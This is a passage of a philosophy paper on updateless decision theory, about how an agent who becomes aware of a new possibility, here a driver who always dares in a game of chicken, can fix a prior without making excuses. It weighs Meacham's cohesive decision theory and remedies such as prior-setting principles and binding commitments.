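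If there is a fact about what she would have believed, it may be an accident. She might have set p low only because she was cheerful that day. Still, the accident would have happened before the predictor's dare, so she can't have made it up afterwards as an excuse. I think that is the main advantage of asking what she would have believed, though she may be tempted to misremember.

Meacham considers three readings of "initial credences". They could be the first credences you ever had, but giving those a special role seems arbitrary, and Alice's would be no use because they didn't cover the crazy type. They could be the ur-priors you ought to have. Or they could be the initial credences of an ideal person in your situation, a suggestion Meacham credits to Dennis Whitcomb. Objective Bayesians get a single answer from the second reading, but permissivists may get many from the second and the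 third. A later paper by Meacham finds that authors who appeal to ur-priors understand them in different ways, which solve different problems.

People have also asked Meacham why it is reasonable to act on your initial credences instead of your current ones. He replies that it is hard to state this worry without begging the question. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by your current credences, the objection assumes that cohesive decision theory is false. If it means doing what the theory prescribes, an agent who follows the theory is being reasonable. Meacham thinks we should judge the theory by whether it gives the right verdicts. His reply answers a critic who prefers current credences, but not Alice, who accepts that she should use initial credences and wants to know which ones.

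### Can she reconstruct a prior at all?

One critic of the open-minded proposal was suspicious of reconstructing a prior. This requires working out what you would have believed with all your present logical knowledge but no empirical evidence, and the critic doubted that the two are distinct enough to separate.

Suppose Alice reads a newspaper report about a crash and first hears there of drivers who always dare. She should keep the idea, because her awareness has grown, and ignore the report, because it is evidence. But if she estimates how common such drivers are by thinking about how evolution might produce them, she is using biology, which she also learned from evidence.

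Macé and colleagues can answer part of this. Their agent goes back only to time 0, so Alice has to set aside only what she has learned since she became updateless. She can still use any biology she knew then. The difficulty remains for things she learned later that mix facts with reasoning, such as an argument about how to set priors that relies on a study of real drivers.

I think the objection shows that reconstructed priors are vague, which is less serious than being meaningless. But the vagueness has much the same effect as permissivism. If Alice can't tell whether the biology lesson counts, p might be 1/20 or 1/5, and she can again choose the value she likes. So even if exactly one prior is rational, a defender of Uniqueness faces a similar problem in practice unless she can find out which one it is.

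### Remedies

Alice's most direct remedy is to adopt, early on, general principles for setting priors of the kind Macé and colleagues favour. If she already had such a principle, it would fix p when she thought of the crazy type, and a predictor who knew the principle could work out what she would do. Several principles might be permissible, but she would choose between them before she knew which one would let her swerve.

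But the principles may also change as she reflects, which would again let her make excuses. Alice could conveniently adopt the principle of indifference just after he dares. To help her tell corrections from excuses, I suggest that she change a principle only if she would have accepted the same argument for the change had it favored daring. This test relies on her honesty, but it would catch the obvious cases.

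It also matters how Alice binds herself to the principle. Meacham distinguishes two kinds of binding. In one, the agent has extra options, each of which leads straight to the result of following some plan. In the other, she has the resolve to carry out whatever she plans. If Alice can build her principle into the car's controls, she has the first kind. Otherwise, she has to rely on resolve, which may fail when she most needs it.

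Meacham rejects, for decision theories in general, the defence that an agent who can't bind herself is just unlucky and that her bad results are no objection to the theory she follows. Someone who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, so her success doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to someone who can't. For the same reason, it isn't enough that an updateless agent would do well if it had fixed its principles in time, because some agents will first notice the problem after the other driver has dared.

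Alternatively, Alice could stay close to her old prior. In the three-type game, the ratio rule implies that she should swerve once she has given "crazy" 0.06. Schipper expects the rule to become more important in economics, where it lets theorists compare people's relative credences at different levels of awareness, for example when designing contracts. It also helps a predictor, who knows that Alice's relative credences in the old types won't change. But she can still give "crazy" either 0.05 or 0.06, and that difference is enough to reverse her commitment. And if staying close is a goal in itself, she will stay closest by giving the crazy type zero credence, which makes her closed-minded and leads her to crash.

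Under Schipper's own model, Alice could move to the second prior only if she already had some confidence that a normal predictor was about twice as likely as a soft one, so she couldn't invent a prior on the spot. But she could still influence the result by choosing how many extensions to divide her confidence among.

Finally, she could treat her own standards as binding without claiming that they are uniquely rational. Like the teacher with her marking scheme, she would refuse to switch after seeing the results, even though other standards were open to her. Her reason is practical, since a commitment can't deter anyone if she may change the standard behind it whenever she likes. She can still conclude from the dare that he is probably crazy, and bet on it, while judging her plan by the prior that her standards gave her.

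I think the other two remedies depend on this one, because neither a principle nor a ratio rule will help Alice if she feels free to drop it. This remedy is also the riskiest, because if her standards are bad, she will be stuck with them, as the closed-minded agent is stuck with a bad plan. So she has to leave some room for correcting them, but the more room she leaves, the harder it is for others to rely on her.

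None of these remedies ensures that two agents' commitments fit together. Soto's worry about two agents who both commit to being aggressive still applies when each has a steady, principled prior. If only one prior were rational and both agents could work it out, each could at least reason about what the other would conclude. If several priors are permissible, the agents need to find out about each other's priors before they commit.
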